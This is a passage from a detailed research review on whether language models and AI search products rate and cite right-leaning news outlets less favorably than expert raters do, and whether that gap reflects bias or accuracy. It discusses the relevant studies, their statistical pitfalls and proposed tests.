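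The finding that right-leaning keywords appear almost exclusively with unreliable outlets is also weaker than it sounds. The researchers calculated a keyword's leaning by averaging the leanings of the outlets it described, from −1 for left to +1 for right. If a model calls half of the unreliable outlets right-leaning, a quarter centrist and a quarter left-leaning, then a word like "clickbait", applied to those outlets at random, would score about +0.25 and count as right-leaning. The chart may therefore mostly reflect the fact that the outlets rated unreliable lean right.

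The earlier version also included an experiment with agents, models that can use tools to carry out a task in several steps. Agents built on Gemini and GPT rated 71 outlets. They could download pages, search the web and use a second model to analyze text. Gemini examined specific articles for only 21% of the outlets and GPT for 33%. Gemini searched the web for 23% of the outlets and GPT for 20%.

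These low figures partly reflect the instructions. The agents were told to focus on the home page and to search only if a page failed to download or lacked information they needed. They were also forbidden to look up other people's ratings or opinions of the outlet, which is one of the first things a careful reader might do. The figures also depend on how accurately the agents reported their own steps. Even so, both agents assessed transparency more often than anything else, and a home page often doesn't show who owns a site or how it corrects errors, so a thorough investigator would probably have searched more often.

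The choice of criteria may matter more for the political gap. Gemini examined language and tone mostly for outlets it considered right-leaning, while GPT did so more evenly across the spectrum. An agent that checks one side's tone and the other side's corrections policy is judging them by different tests, which could create a gap even if each check were fair. But with only 71 outlets, the pattern could easily be due to chance.

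### The "epistemia" thesis

For the published version, Loru and colleagues replaced this experiment with the more controlled comparison of Gemini agents and 50 volunteers. Nearly all the agents and volunteers ranked factual accuracy as the most important criterion. The agents also consistently ranked transparency about ownership in their top three. The volunteers rarely did, and cared more about manipulative language and professional writing.

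The researchers concluded that models imitate judgment without exercising it. They call the result "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge that arises when a plausible answer takes the place of checking. They think people probably rank accuracy first because they understand and analyze what they read, while models do so because of statistical patterns in their training data.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) turned this into a general theory in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. A language model repeatedly picks a likely next word, or piece of a word, given the text so far. They argue that nothing in this process distinguishes a true continuation from a false one. They divide human judgment into seven stages, from perceiving a situation to weighing values, and argue that a model does something fundamentally different at each. An article in Scientific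 American applies the idea to news headlines. According to the article, even when models reached the same conclusions as people, their justifications reflected patterns in language.

Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept that fluent answers can make people skip checking, but they think the theory compares the wrong things. It compares a person who has a lifetime of experience and the support of institutions with a model stripped of the tools, users and organizations around it. People are often overconfident and poor at suspending judgment too, and human knowledge is reliable largely because written records, reviewers and procedures catch mistakes. They point out that astronomers can learn from a telescope even though it doesn't see as a person does. They would ask which part of the work people have handed to the model, and who checks the result.

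This objection applies well to news ratings. Several people check each NewsGuard rating before publication, but in most of the experiments described so far, a model gets one prompt and nobody reviews its answer. The volunteers aren't a good example of careful human judgment either, because they had only 15 to 20 minutes to choose their criteria and rate six websites. The experiment shows that the two groups chose different criteria, but it didn't measure how either group reasoned.

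Eldifrawi and colleagues' system is a harder case for the thesis, because it uses a language model to compare articles with evidence and gets good results on unfamiliar sites. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that the search and other tools used in systems like this make a model "more convincing rather than more knowing". But they also say that epistemia can persist when a model's answers are accurate, so no result about accuracy could refute the thesis. The thesis may be right about what knowledge is, but it doesn't predict which outlets a model will misjudge. To predict that, it is more useful to ask whether a rating changes with the outlet's name or with the content, and the experiments suggest that the name usually matters more when the model can see it.

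### Published ratings in the training data

A model may have learned an outlet's reputation from the experts' ratings in its training data. Wenzel Neves and colleagues searched their three models' explanations for the names of rating organizations. GPT-OSS mentioned MBFC 88 times and AllSides 45 times, a total equal to just under 2% of its answers. Llama mentioned MBFC three times, AllSides once and NewsGuard six times. Mixtral never mentioned the rating sources the researchers used.

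A model that names MBFC when rating an outlet was almost certainly trained on text about MBFC. But that text may not have included MBFC's entry for the outlet, and even if it did, the model may get the label wrong or not use it in its rating. It may cite MBFC because people often do so when they discuss an outlet's reliability, just as it might describe Reuters as "well-established". A model can also use a rating it has memorized without naming the source.

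The results by model suggest that a model's mentions of MBFC are a poor guide to how much it relies on MBFC's ratings. Mixtral never named MBFC, yet its ratings of American outlets agreed with MBFC's slightly more closely than GPT-OSS's did. These figures don't show that GPT-OSS gained any advantage from remembering MBFC's labels.

Comparing a model's ratings with a second rater's would better test whether the model memorized the first rater's labels. If a model's correlation with MBFC is 0.84 only because it partly memorized MBFC's labels, its correlation with NewsGuard should be about 0.84 × 0.81 = 0.68, because MBFC's and NewsGuard's ratings have a correlation of 0.81. If the model learned outlets' general reputations from many sources, it should agree with both raters about equally. Researchers could also look at outlets whose ratings changed after the model's training ended. A model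 that still gives the old rating is more likely to be repeating something from its training data than assessing the outlet, although that could be the outlet's old reputation rather than the rater's label.

Besides expert ratings, a model could learn an outlet's reputation from Wikipedia's public list of discouraged sources, encyclopedia articles, press criticism and fact-checks. These texts often influence each other, so it is hard to trace a model's rating to any one of them. The *Daily Mail*'s rating in Liao and Cao's study is a small clue that the model didn't simply copy such lists. Wikipedia's editors decided in 2017 to generally stop using the newspaper as a source, and MBFC gives it a low rating, but the model's log-odds of calling it credible were +1.48, or a probability of about 81%.

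Whether models copy experts' ratings or learn outlets' general reputations affects how to explain the political gap. Copying alone can't make models rate right-leaning outlets lower than experts do, so that gap must come from something the models add to the experts' ratings or learned elsewhere.

### Political leaning as a cue

Models may use an outlet's politics to estimate its reliability, and they can identify those politics. In *LLMs Left, right, and center*, Hernandes and Corsi (2024) gave GPT-4 the addresses of 5,877 websites and asked it to place each on a seven-point scale from far left to far right. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.89 with MBFC's labels. But GPT-4 gave no classification for about two thirds of the sites, especially unpopular and centrist ones. The correlation covers only the remaining sites, which were probably easier to classify, and leaving out centrist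 sites also tends to raise a correlation.

GPT-4 placed sites an average of 0.08 points to the left of MBFC's placements, on a scale where neighboring labels are one point apart. Agreement was weakest for the least popular quarter of the sites, where the correlation was still 0.64.

Newer models contain similar information. In Wenzel Neves and colleagues' study, the models' correlations with MBFC's bias labels were 0.83 to 0.85 for American outlets and 0.93 to 0.97 for German ones. In Yang and Menczer's study, the average correlation with experts' reliability ratings was only about 0.5. The sets of outlets differ too much for an exact comparison, but models often seem to identify an outlet's political leaning better than its accuracy.

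In that situation, a good statistical guess combines what the model knows about the outlet with what it knows about similar outlets:

estimate = w × evidence about the outlet + (1 − w) × average for its group

The weight w is close to 1 when the model has a lot of evidence about an individual outlet and close to 0 when it has very little. Suppose w is 0.5 and the averages are 0.75 for left-leaning outlets and 0.55 for right-leaning ones, as in the earlier invented example. The table shows the resulting estimates for left- and right-leaning outlets with the same individual evidence.

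| Evidence about the outlet | Estimate if left-leaning | Estimate if right-leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Good (0.90) | 0.825 | 0.725 |
| Poor (0.30) | 0.525 | 0.425 |

The right-leaning outlet scores 0.10 lower in both rows because of its group. A model that worked like this would tend to reject good right-leaning outlets and accept poor left-leaning ones, which is the pattern Loru and colleagues observed. It could make these errors even if the group averages were correct.

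However, a model that assumed the correct average for each side could not produce the gap Yang and Menczer found. If its evidence about individual outlets is right on average, its estimates for right-leaning outlets still average 0.55, the same as the experts' ratings. The gap appears only if the model assumes an average that is too low for the right or too high for the left. If it assumed an average of 0.45 for the right, its estimates would average 0.50, which is 0.05 below the experts' average.

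Loru and colleagues' explanation could account for such an error. They suggest that extremist rhetoric and misinformation often appear together in training data, so a model may treat legitimate conservative journalism as suspect when it uses some of the same language. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the ratings and keywords and didn't examine the training data. This evidence also doesn't establish that political leaning itself lowers a rating, because outlets on the left and right differ in many other ways. Researchers could test this by asking a model to rate invented outlets whose descriptions give the same staff, corrections and ownership and differ only in politics.

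### First training or later tuning

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. First, they train it to predict the text in an enormous collection of documents. Then they tune it to follow instructions, using example answers, human feedback and other methods. The model could learn to associate particular outlets with high or low reliability in either stage.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* tested a simple version of the first possibility. The prompts asked models to compare outlets on "journalistic standards", so models might favor outlets whose names often appear in text that mentions that phrase. The researchers counted the documents containing both the phrase and an outlet's name in ten large collections of training text. The counts didn't explain the rankings. Fox News ranked low despite appearing in more of these documents than CNN or the BBC, which both ranked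 high.

That rules out a crude explanation, but the ratings could still come from the first stage of training. A document that accuses Fox News of abandoning journalistic standards adds as much to the count as one that praises it, so many critical documents would produce the high count and low rank that the researchers found. An outlet's reputation can also come from text that never uses that phrase, such as a fact-check or a report about a lawsuit. The ten collections are widely used, but they are not a record of what each tested model was trained on. To learn more, researchers would have to classify what the passages say about each outlet.

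The same study has evidence that later tuning matters. It compared two models built on the same base, Llama 3.1 8B. Meta tuned one to follow instructions, and DeepSeek tuned the other on answers from its reasoning model, R1. The two started with the same knowledge but had markedly different source preferences, so tuning must be able to add to what a model knows about outlets or change how it uses that knowledge. But the paper describes this difference while discussing how strong models' preferences are, and one pair of small models can't show whether tuning usually moves ratings to the left or right.

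Other evidence suggests that the ratings come from the first stage. Models from different companies rank outlets similarly, and they probably share much of their web text, whereas each company does its own tuning. Larger models also tend to have stronger preferences than smaller ones from the same company, perhaps because they retain more of their training text. In one family of models, Liao and Cao found that credibility scores had a range of 2.2 log-odds for the model with 2 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), 4.6 for the one with 8 billion, and 12.9 for the one with 14 billion. But two models of about 7 billion parameters had ranges of 2.3 and 10.9. Liao and Cao attribute this difference to the text used in the first stage, but the two models could also differ in their tuning.

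Neither kind of evidence is decisive. Companies may tune their models on similar examples, or on answers from each other's models, so agreement between their models could also come from tuning. Research on other biases suggests that both stages of training play a part. *In Agents We Trust* discusses work by Itzhak and colleagues, who found that models' cognitive biases mostly originate in the first stage and that tuning can intensify them. Similarly, a model could learn news outlets' reputations in the first stage, and tuning could then determine how strongly they affect its answers.

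Researchers should be able to find out where the ratings come from, because some developers publish their training text and copies of the model from different stages of training. Researchers could have each copy rate the same outlets and compare the results with experts' ratings. If the gap were already there before tuning, they could search the training text for its source. If it appeared only afterwards, they could repeat the tuning with some examples left out to see which ones produced it.

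## Do these ratings affect which sources models recommend and cite?

An outlet's reputation affects what models select. In controlled tests, most of the larger models prefer articles that carry the names of left-leaning and centrist outlets, and changing the names changes their choices. Most studies of AI search products also find that they cite left-leaning news outlets far more than right-leaning ones. But search rankings, access to websites and licensing deals can influence what these products cite, so those citations are weaker evidence about the models' own ratings.

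### Similar stories under different names

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* compared twelve models' direct rankings of outlets with their choices between articles. In the indirect test, each model acted as a news editor and chose which of two articles to publish. ChatGPT had written both articles about the same event, such as a concert that ended early because of rain. The researchers labelled them with different outlets' names, using 25 pairs of articles and 60 outlets, 20 each from the left, centre and right. If a model's choices had depended only on the text, it would have chosen each outlet about half the time.

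The researchers calculated the percentage of its comparisons that each outlet won. The table shows the standard deviation of these percentages, which measures how strongly a model prefers some outlets to others. The standard deviation would be 0 if every outlet won half its comparisons, and a little over 29 if the model ranked all 60 outlets and always chose the higher-ranked one.

| Model | Ranking outlets directly | Choosing between articles |
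|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 29.0 | 18.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 29.2 | 21.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.4 | 19.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.7 | 10.7 |
| Phi-4 | 29.2 | 19.6 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 26.8 | 18.2 |
| Mistral Nemo | 28.8 | 10.3 |
| Ministral 8B | 28.5 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.7 | 21.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.7 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Llama 8B) | 21.3 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen 7B) | 19.6 | 16.3 |

When asked directly, nine of the twelve models gave a nearly complete ranking of the outlets. Their preferences were weaker when they chose between articles, and for some models they almost disappeared. The smaller Qwen model ranked outlets nearly as firmly as the larger one, but outlet names had much less effect on which articles it chose.

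The order of the outlets could also change between a model's direct and indirect rankings, and the correlation between the two varied widely across models. GPT-4.1 Mini, for example, tended to favor outlets with fewer followers on X when it ranked them directly, but gave more weight to high follower counts when it chose articles. The researchers concluded that learning a model's preferences in practice requires testing it under realistic conditions. So a low rating on request, like those Yang and Menczer collected, doesn't show how much a model will avoid an outlet.

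A source's name can affect a model's choice only if the model recognizes it. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when given the service's name, but only 53% of the time, close to chance, when given its handle on X.

The prompt's instruction to choose "based on journalistic standards" may have made outlets' names matter more than they usually would, because an outlet's reputation is relevant to those standards. A question about what happened at a concert gives a chatbot less reason to take reputation into account.

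### Swapping the names on real articles

The same researchers then used real news from AllSides, which collects articles from the left, centre and right about the same event. The paper's main text describes a sample of 3,855 events with three articles each, but its appendix lists 3,855 articles in total, which would make 1,285 events. The model again played an editor and picked one of the three articles. The researchers varied the order of the articles and ran the test with the outlets' names hidden, shown, and swapped between articles, so that a right-leaning outlet's article might carry a left-leaning outlet's name.

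Comparing these conditions separates the effect of the article's text from the effect of the outlet's name. A model that chose at random would pick the right-leaning article a third of the time. As an invented example, suppose a model picks it 25% of the time with the names hidden and 15% with them shown. The drop from 33% to 25% comes from the text, and the further drop to 15% comes from the name. If the article's share rises to 35% when it carries a left-leaning outlet's name, that confirms the name's effect.

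Most of the larger models favored left-leaning and centrist outlets when they could see the outlets' names. When the researchers put those names on right-leaning articles, the models often picked those articles. The smaller models in the Llama, Qwen, Phi and Mistral families chose more evenly.

However, the models were already less likely to pick right-leaning articles when the outlets' names were hidden. This may be because the prompt asked for a well-written, informative and unbiased article, and the right-leaning articles in the sample were more opinionated. The models may also have judged conservative framing more harshly than equally strong liberal framing. Or they may have recognized some sources anyway, because an article mentioned its own outlet or a model had seen it in training. To find out, the researchers would need people of different politics to rate the same unlabeled articles.

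The effect of the names is easier to interpret, but like a raw gap, it doesn't show whether models penalize right-leaning outlets more than experts' ratings would justify, because an editor who chose articles by NewsGuard score would probably also favor left-leaning and centrist outlets.

### Citing sources from memory

Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of LLMs for Countering Misinformation*, tested whether models show similar preferences when they name sources themselves. They gave GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku 12 political statements and asked each model to support or refute every statement with headlines from ten listed outlets, of which four leaned left, three were centrist and three leaned right. They repeated each request 160 times, for 1,920 answers per model.

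GPT-4o mini and Claude mostly cited the *Washington Post*, *The New York Times* and CNN, and rarely the *Washington Examiner*, the *New York Post* or Fox News. Gemini's preference was less clear, because 99.4% of its final answers named none of the ten outlets.

The models had no web search and seem to have invented most of the headlines. The researchers searched a news database for each one and found nothing similar for 3,990 of GPT-4o mini's 4,096 citations or for 1,795 of Claude's 1,805. Whether a model attributes an invented headline to the *Post* or the *Examiner* must therefore depend on its training or the prompt, not on search rankings, paywalls or licensing deals.

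However, the model may be producing the names it has seen most often next to political facts, rather than judging reliability. The list also had one more left-leaning outlet than right-leaning ones, so random choices would have named a left-leaning outlet 40% of the time and a right-leaning one 30%. And with only 12 statements, the topics could have favored outlets that cover them heavily.

### What AI search products cite

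In AI search products, a search system usually finds pages and the model then writes an answer that cites some of them. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) is the largest study of real users' questions. It covers more than 366,000 citations by 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity between March and May 2025. About 9% of the citations were to news outlets, and the table shows how these were distributed. Most of the remaining citations in the political columns went to outlets that Yang classed as centrist.

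| Provider | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | High-quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 0.3% | 96.2% |
| Google | 26.3% | 0.8% | 92.2% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 1.2% | 89.7% |

The gap is huge, but the left- and right-leaning labels need careful interpretation. Yang used the audience scores from DomainDemo and called an outlet left-leaning below −0.33 and right-leaning above 0.33. At those cutoffs, one party's users share an outlet's links at about twice the other party's rate. Many foreign outlets count as left-leaning because American Democrats shared them more than Republicans did. Five of the 20 news sites that OpenAI's models cited most are labeled left-leaning: Spain's *El País*, France's *Le Monde*, the Russian business site RBC, *The Atlantic* and Know Your Meme, a site about internet jokes. Citing them is weak evidence of a preference in American politics. The scarcity of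 right-leaning outlets is harder to dismiss, although most of the questions weren't political.

OpenAI's list also suggests that business arrangements matter. Reuters and the Associated Press together received 35% of its news citations, followed by the *Financial Times*, *Axios* and *Time*. OpenAI had signed deals with the publishers of all five, and with those of *El País*, *Le Monde* and *The Atlantic*. *The New York Times*, which was suing OpenAI, was among Perplexity's 20 most-cited outlets but not OpenAI's, even though models tend to rate it very highly. But the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Post* didn't make OpenAI's top 20 either, although their owner, News Corp, had a deal with OpenAI.

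Yang found that the left-leaning tendency remained in a regression that controlled for the question's topic and purpose, the user's country and other factors. The users' questions are therefore less likely to be the cause, but Yang acknowledges that the regression can't show whether the cause is the model or the search system.

### Comparisons with ordinary search engines

If models' low ratings of right-leaning outlets drive their citations, AI search should cite those outlets less than ordinary search does. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, put nearly 56,000 queries to six AI search products and to Google and Bing. They scored the sites with MBFC's bias ratings, from −10 for the far left to +10 for the far right. The sources from all eight leaned left on average, including those from Google and Bing, so search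 results can lean left even when a language model doesn't choose them.

The study also found differences between the AI products. Sites scoring below −5 made up 6.4% of those Gemini cited. A few sites can strongly affect these figures. Wikipedia alone accounted for nearly a third of all citations with MBFC ratings and 41% of Gemini's, so the averages depend heavily on its score. About half the ratings gave only a category, such as "Left-Center", so the researchers used the category's average score instead.

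Search rankings probably explain part of the pattern. When a site appeared in both an AI product's answer and the ordinary search results, it was most often the top search result. But only 38% of all the sites appeared in both, so AI products don't just copy the first page of Google. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) compared citations by GPT, Gemini and Claude with results from the search engine Brave. The share of primary sources in the citations was correlated with their share in the search results, although GPT's mix of sources differed most from Brave's. The study measured types of source, not political leaning, but search rankings could affect both.

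*The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) compared Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its results page, with the ordinary results for the same queries in 2024 and 2025. The summaries cited significantly fewer left-leaning sources and significantly more right-leaning and centrist ones, the opposite of what right-leaning outlets' lower ratings would lead us to expect. They also cited more sources with low or medium credibility. These findings are compatible with Zhang and colleagues' results, because AI Overviews could lean left overall but less than ordinary search.

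Their evidence is also limited, because MBFC rated only about a fifth of the sites, and the queries covered shopping, health, technology and general knowledge, with no separate category for politics. Still, if a model's ratings controlled its citations, AI Overviews should have shifted in the opposite direction.

The direction can also depend on the country. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) examined an Icelandic service's answers to 287 questions. Of the 153 citations the researchers could match to a survey of news audiences, 57% went to outlets with right-leaning audiences. The service never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. The search system may not have found RÚV's pages or been able to read them. A low reliability rating seems unlikely to explain why RÚV was never cited at all.

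Technical barriers could push citations in either direction. If left-leaning newspapers put more of their articles behind paywalls or block more of the crawlers that AI companies use to collect web pages, right-leaning sites will gain citations even if the model rates them lower. Some AI products also refuse to handle any article from certain outlets. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) excluded some outlets because of refusals that didn't depend on the article.

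### Citations in fact-checks

Political fact-checking is a more direct test, since nearly all the questions are political. DeVerna and colleagues asked models to check about 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated, then scored the websites the models cited for reliability and political leaning. OpenAI's two search models, GPT-4o Search and its mini version, linked to at least one page in 59% to 72% of their answers. The sites they cited tended to have high NewsGuard scores and left-leaning audiences.

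PolitiFact, the most-cited site, has a NewsGuard score of 100 and an audience score of about −0.3, which would put it in the centre by Yang's cutoffs. The pattern remained when the researchers removed PolitiFact and when they replaced NewsGuard's scores with Lin and colleagues' aggregate.

The task may explain much of this. The models were checking claims that fact-checkers had already investigated, so the most relevant pages were often on fact-checking sites. FactCheck.org and Snopes were among the most-cited sources. A model that chose the most relevant page would cite mostly fact-checkers, and its citations would lean left if those sites' audiences did. DeVerna and colleagues add that the search system could be biased, or that accuracy and political leaning could be correlated among the available sources.

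They couldn't make the same comparison for Google's models, which almost never cited anything. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a link in only 14 answers. Newer products cite sources much more often. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash linked to a source in 98.3% of its answers and GPT-5 in 97.8%, though the prompts asked for sources.

### Current models with fixed search results

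The best test of recent models is *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026), which gave six models five questions about the 2026 American midterm elections and a search tool that always returned the same ten articles for each question. Three articles came from left-leaning outlets, three from centrist outlets and three from right-leaning outlets, according to AllSides. The tenth contained a false claim or conspiracy theory. Hagar shuffled the results and saved copies of the articles for the models to open, so neither search ranking nor paywalls could affect which articles they chose.

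Hagar scored the first three articles that each answer cited:

balance = (right-leaning articles − left-leaning articles) / articles counted

All six models' citations leaned left, with scores from −0.10 for Claude Fable 5.1 to −0.36 for GPT-6.1 Sol. In answers with at least three citations, a score of −0.36 means about one more left-leaning than right-leaning article among the first three, and −0.10 means one extra left-leaning article in roughly every three answers. The choice of articles matters more for the GPT models because they cited only about three of the ten articles per answer, while the Claude models cited about seven.

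The lean in these models can't come from a shortage of right-leaning articles or from a licensing deal that blocks access to them, but it could come from the articles' content. Hagar took most of the articles from answers that real AI systems had given to the same questions. For three of the five questions, those answers cited too few right-leaning articles, so Hagar found five of the 15 right-leaning articles separately. If those five were less relevant to the questions, a model could cite them less regardless of who published them. Hagar didn't test this by hiding or swapping the outlets' names.

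Information about the user can considerably change which outlets a model cites. Hagar repeated the test with a one-sentence "memory" about the user, of the kind that chatbots save from earlier conversations. When the memory said that the user liked to read a particular right-leaning outlet, GPT-6.1 Sol included that outlet in its first three citations 78% of the time, up from 24%. A memory that the user was a Republican moved the average balance of the six models 0.125 to the right. A memory that the user was a Democrat had no significant effect, perhaps because the citations already leaned left.

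A third memory described a user who distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about problems with the election's integrity. It moved citations to the right by about as much as the Republican memory did. It also raised the share of Claude Opus 5.5's answers that cited the article with the false claim or conspiracy theory from 24% to 54%, although citing an article doesn't necessarily mean endorsing it. The three GPT models never cited any of these articles.

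## Are the lower ratings bias, or do they track accuracy?

The lower ratings probably reflect both bias and accuracy. Differences in reliability seem to explain much of why models favor left-leaning outlets, but for some models, political leaning still matters after researchers control for reliability. It is hard to say how much of the remaining difference is bias, because the measures of reliability are themselves expert opinions.

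### Three hypotheses

People who argue about the lower ratings often have different claims in mind. To separate them, we can write a model's rating as

rating = a + b × accuracy + c × right

Here "accuracy" means the outlet's actual accuracy, not experts' ratings of it, and "right" is 1 for a right-leaning outlet and 0 for a left-leaning one.

| Hypothesis | What it claims | What happens to two equally accurate outlets, one from each side |
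|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Leaning matters only because one side is less accurate on average, so c = 0 | They get the same rating on average |
| Leaning | Leaning right lowers the rating at equal accuracy, so c is negative | The right-leaning outlet gets a lower rating |
| Reputation | The rating repeats published opinion of the outlet | They get the same rating only if published opinion treats them equally |

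The accuracy and leaning hypotheses can't both be true of the same model, but the reputation hypothesis is compatible with either, because a model that repeats published opinion is exactly as fair as that opinion. If published opinion follows accuracy except for a 5-point penalty on every right-leaning outlet, a model that repeats it has a c of −5. If there is no penalty, c is 0, and the model tracks accuracy without having checked any articles.

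A model's ratings can be accurate even if it learned them from training data. A student who learns the speed of light from a textbook has the right answer because physicists measured it. Text about news outlets includes fact-checks, corrections and reports of lawsuits, which depend partly on what the outlets published. Yang and Menczer suspect that models summarize descriptions of outlets from such text. If an outlet would have had a better reputation had it made fewer errors, the model's rating tracks accuracy indirectly. It does so with a delay, because an outlet that improves after the model's training keeps its old reputation in the model.

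Published opinion includes columns, forum posts and jokes as well as expert ratings, and it may be harsher on right-leaning outlets than the experts are. The reputation hypothesis can therefore explain why models favor left-leaning outlets more than experts do, a gap that copying expert ratings alone would not produce.

### Peterson's test of leaning against trustworthiness

*What does AI consider praiseworthy?* (Peterson, 2024) directly compared the effects of an outlet's political leaning and its trustworthiness. Peterson told models what a user planned to do, rather than asking them to rate outlets, and recorded whether they encouraged the plan, as chatbots often do by opening with a phrase like "That's great to hear".

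Peterson tested six models that were widely used in June 2024: GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 1.5 32B. He gave each model 16 prompts about each outlet. In eight of them the user supported the outlet, for example by promoting it on social media or giving an uncle a subscription, and in the other eight the user opposed it. GPT-3.5 then scored each response +1 for praise or encouragement, 0 for neutral information and −1 for criticism, and a person reviewed the few unclear cases. Peterson calculated an outlet's praise score by reversing the sign for the prompts that opposed it and taking the average.

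He measured the outlets' leaning and trustworthiness with Ad Fontes's bias and reliability scores from 2019. Bias scores ran from −28 on the left to +44 on the right, and reliability scores ran from 1 to 62. Right-leaning outlets tended to score lower on reliability, with a correlation of −0.48. Extreme outlets on both sides scored much lower than centrist ones.

Peterson fitted a separate ordered logit regression for each model, which estimates how each factor changes the log-odds of a more favorable response. He also controlled for how extreme the outlet was and whether the prompt supported or opposed it. The table shows his coefficients and the change they imply across the full range of each scale, which is 72 points for leaning and 61 for trustworthiness. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

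| Model | Leaning, per point | Leaning, full range | Trustworthiness, per point | Trustworthiness, full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | −0.001 | −0.07 | 0.009 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.001 | 0.07 | 0.015* | 0.92 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | −0.001 | −0.07 | 0.006 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −0.006* | −0.43 | 0.018* | 1.10 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.009* | −0.65 | 0.013* | 0.79 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | −0.013* | −0.94 | 0.017* | 1.04 |

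After controlling for trustworthiness, Peterson found a significant effect of political leaning in Gemini, Llama and Qwen, but not in Claude, GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. Peterson concluded that models are biased mainly against untrustworthy sources, and that the effect of leaning is near zero in most models.

That conclusion fits the first three models better than the last two. Peterson describes the significant leaning coefficients as relatively small, but −0.013 looks small only because it is the effect of one point on a 72-point scale. For Qwen, moving from the leftmost outlet to the rightmost cuts the odds of a more favorable response by about 60%, while moving from the least trustworthy outlet to the most trustworthy nearly triples them, so leaning matters about as much as trustworthiness. Peterson's own estimates of how each factor changes the chance of praise support this. Trustworthiness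 had about 1.2 times the effect of leaning for Qwen and Llama, 2.7 times for Gemini, and 5 to 9 times for the other three.

The insignificant results also don't prove that leaning had no effect. The 95% interval for Claude's full-range effect runs from about −0.5 to +0.35, so Claude could have a penalty as large as Gemini's.

Peterson repeated the analysis with AllSides' ratings of leaning, which covered fewer outlets. The effect of leaning on Gemini's ratings was no longer significant in the main type of regression, though it was in a simpler linear one. The effect remained significant for Llama and Qwen, and leaning now mattered more than trustworthiness in Llama's ratings.

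The change of measure also revealed that the Ad Fontes figures placed Newsmax and the *Daily Signal* left of center. AllSides placed both on the right, and Peterson agrees that they belong there. With fewer than 100 outlets, two such mistakes could noticeably weaken the apparent effect of leaning.

Rounding may also hide an effect of extremity. Peterson controlled for extremity with the square of the leaning score, and he reports its coefficient as −0.000 for every model. But a coefficient of −0.0004 would round to the same figure, and because the square of 44 is 1,936, it would lower the log-odds by 0.77 for the rightmost outlet. For the leftmost, at −28, it would lower them by only 0.31. A penalty for extremity that treats both sides alike would therefore fall more heavily on the right in this sample.

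Praise is also an indirect measure of how reliable a model considers an outlet. Many of the plans are unwise for any outlet, such as believing everything it publishes and ignoring all other sources. For every model except Claude, the score depended far more on whether the prompt supported or opposed the outlet than on the outlet's own qualities. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are better evidence about how to separate leaning from trustworthiness than about how current chatbots behave.

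### How a noisy control can create a leaning effect

Peterson's regression compares outlets with the same Ad Fontes score, which is only an estimate of how accurate they are. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) shows why this matters with an example. More people drown in swimming pools on days when more ice cream is sold, because hot weather increases both. In data simulated for 120 summer days, the correlation between ice cream sales and pool deaths was 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to about zero, but controlling for people's rough ratings of how hot it felt reduced it only to 0.33. The ratings captured only part of the effect of the heat, so the regression attributed the rest to ice cream.

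In our case, leaning plays the part of ice cream and accuracy the part of temperature. Suppose a model's ratings depend only on accuracy, so the accuracy hypothesis is true. If a researcher controls for a noisy measure of accuracy, the regression will still show an effect of leaning:

false leaning effect = βρ(1 − λ) / (1 − λρ²)

All variables are in standard deviations. β is the effect of accuracy on the rating, and ρ is the correlation between accuracy and leaning to the right. λ is the share of the variation in the control that reflects real differences in accuracy, and the rest is noise. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* (Zoh, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) derives the correlations for this kind of control, and the formula follows from them.

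With a perfect control, λ is 1 and the false effect disappears. With a useless one, λ is 0 and the false effect is βρ, the whole of the original association. For an intermediate case, take β = 1, ρ = −0.4 and λ = 0.7:

1 × (−0.4) × 0.3 / (1 − 0.7 × 0.16) ≈ −0.14

An outlet one standard deviation further to the right would appear to lose 0.14 standard deviations in its rating because of its politics, even though the model ignored politics.

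A larger sample makes the false effect more likely to reach significance, because it makes the estimate more precise without correcting the error. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often this would happen if 80% of the variation in both the control and the variable of interest was real and the rest was noise. With 300 observations and correlations of 0.4, a test that should give false positives 5% of the time gave them 9% of the time. With 30,000 observations and correlations of only 0.2, it gave them 25% of the time. A study of thousands of outlets could therefore report a highly significant political penalty that comes entirely from noise in the expert ratings.

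Westfall and Yarkoni also found that moderately noisy measures could produce more false positives than very noisy ones. Zoh and colleagues traced this result to the assumption that both variables are equally noisy. If only the control is noisy, the false effect grows steadily as the control gets noisier, so a better measure of accuracy always helps.

Could noise explain Peterson's results? If it were the only cause, the leaning effect divided by the trustworthiness effect, both per standard deviation, would be about

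r(1 − λ) / (λ − r²)

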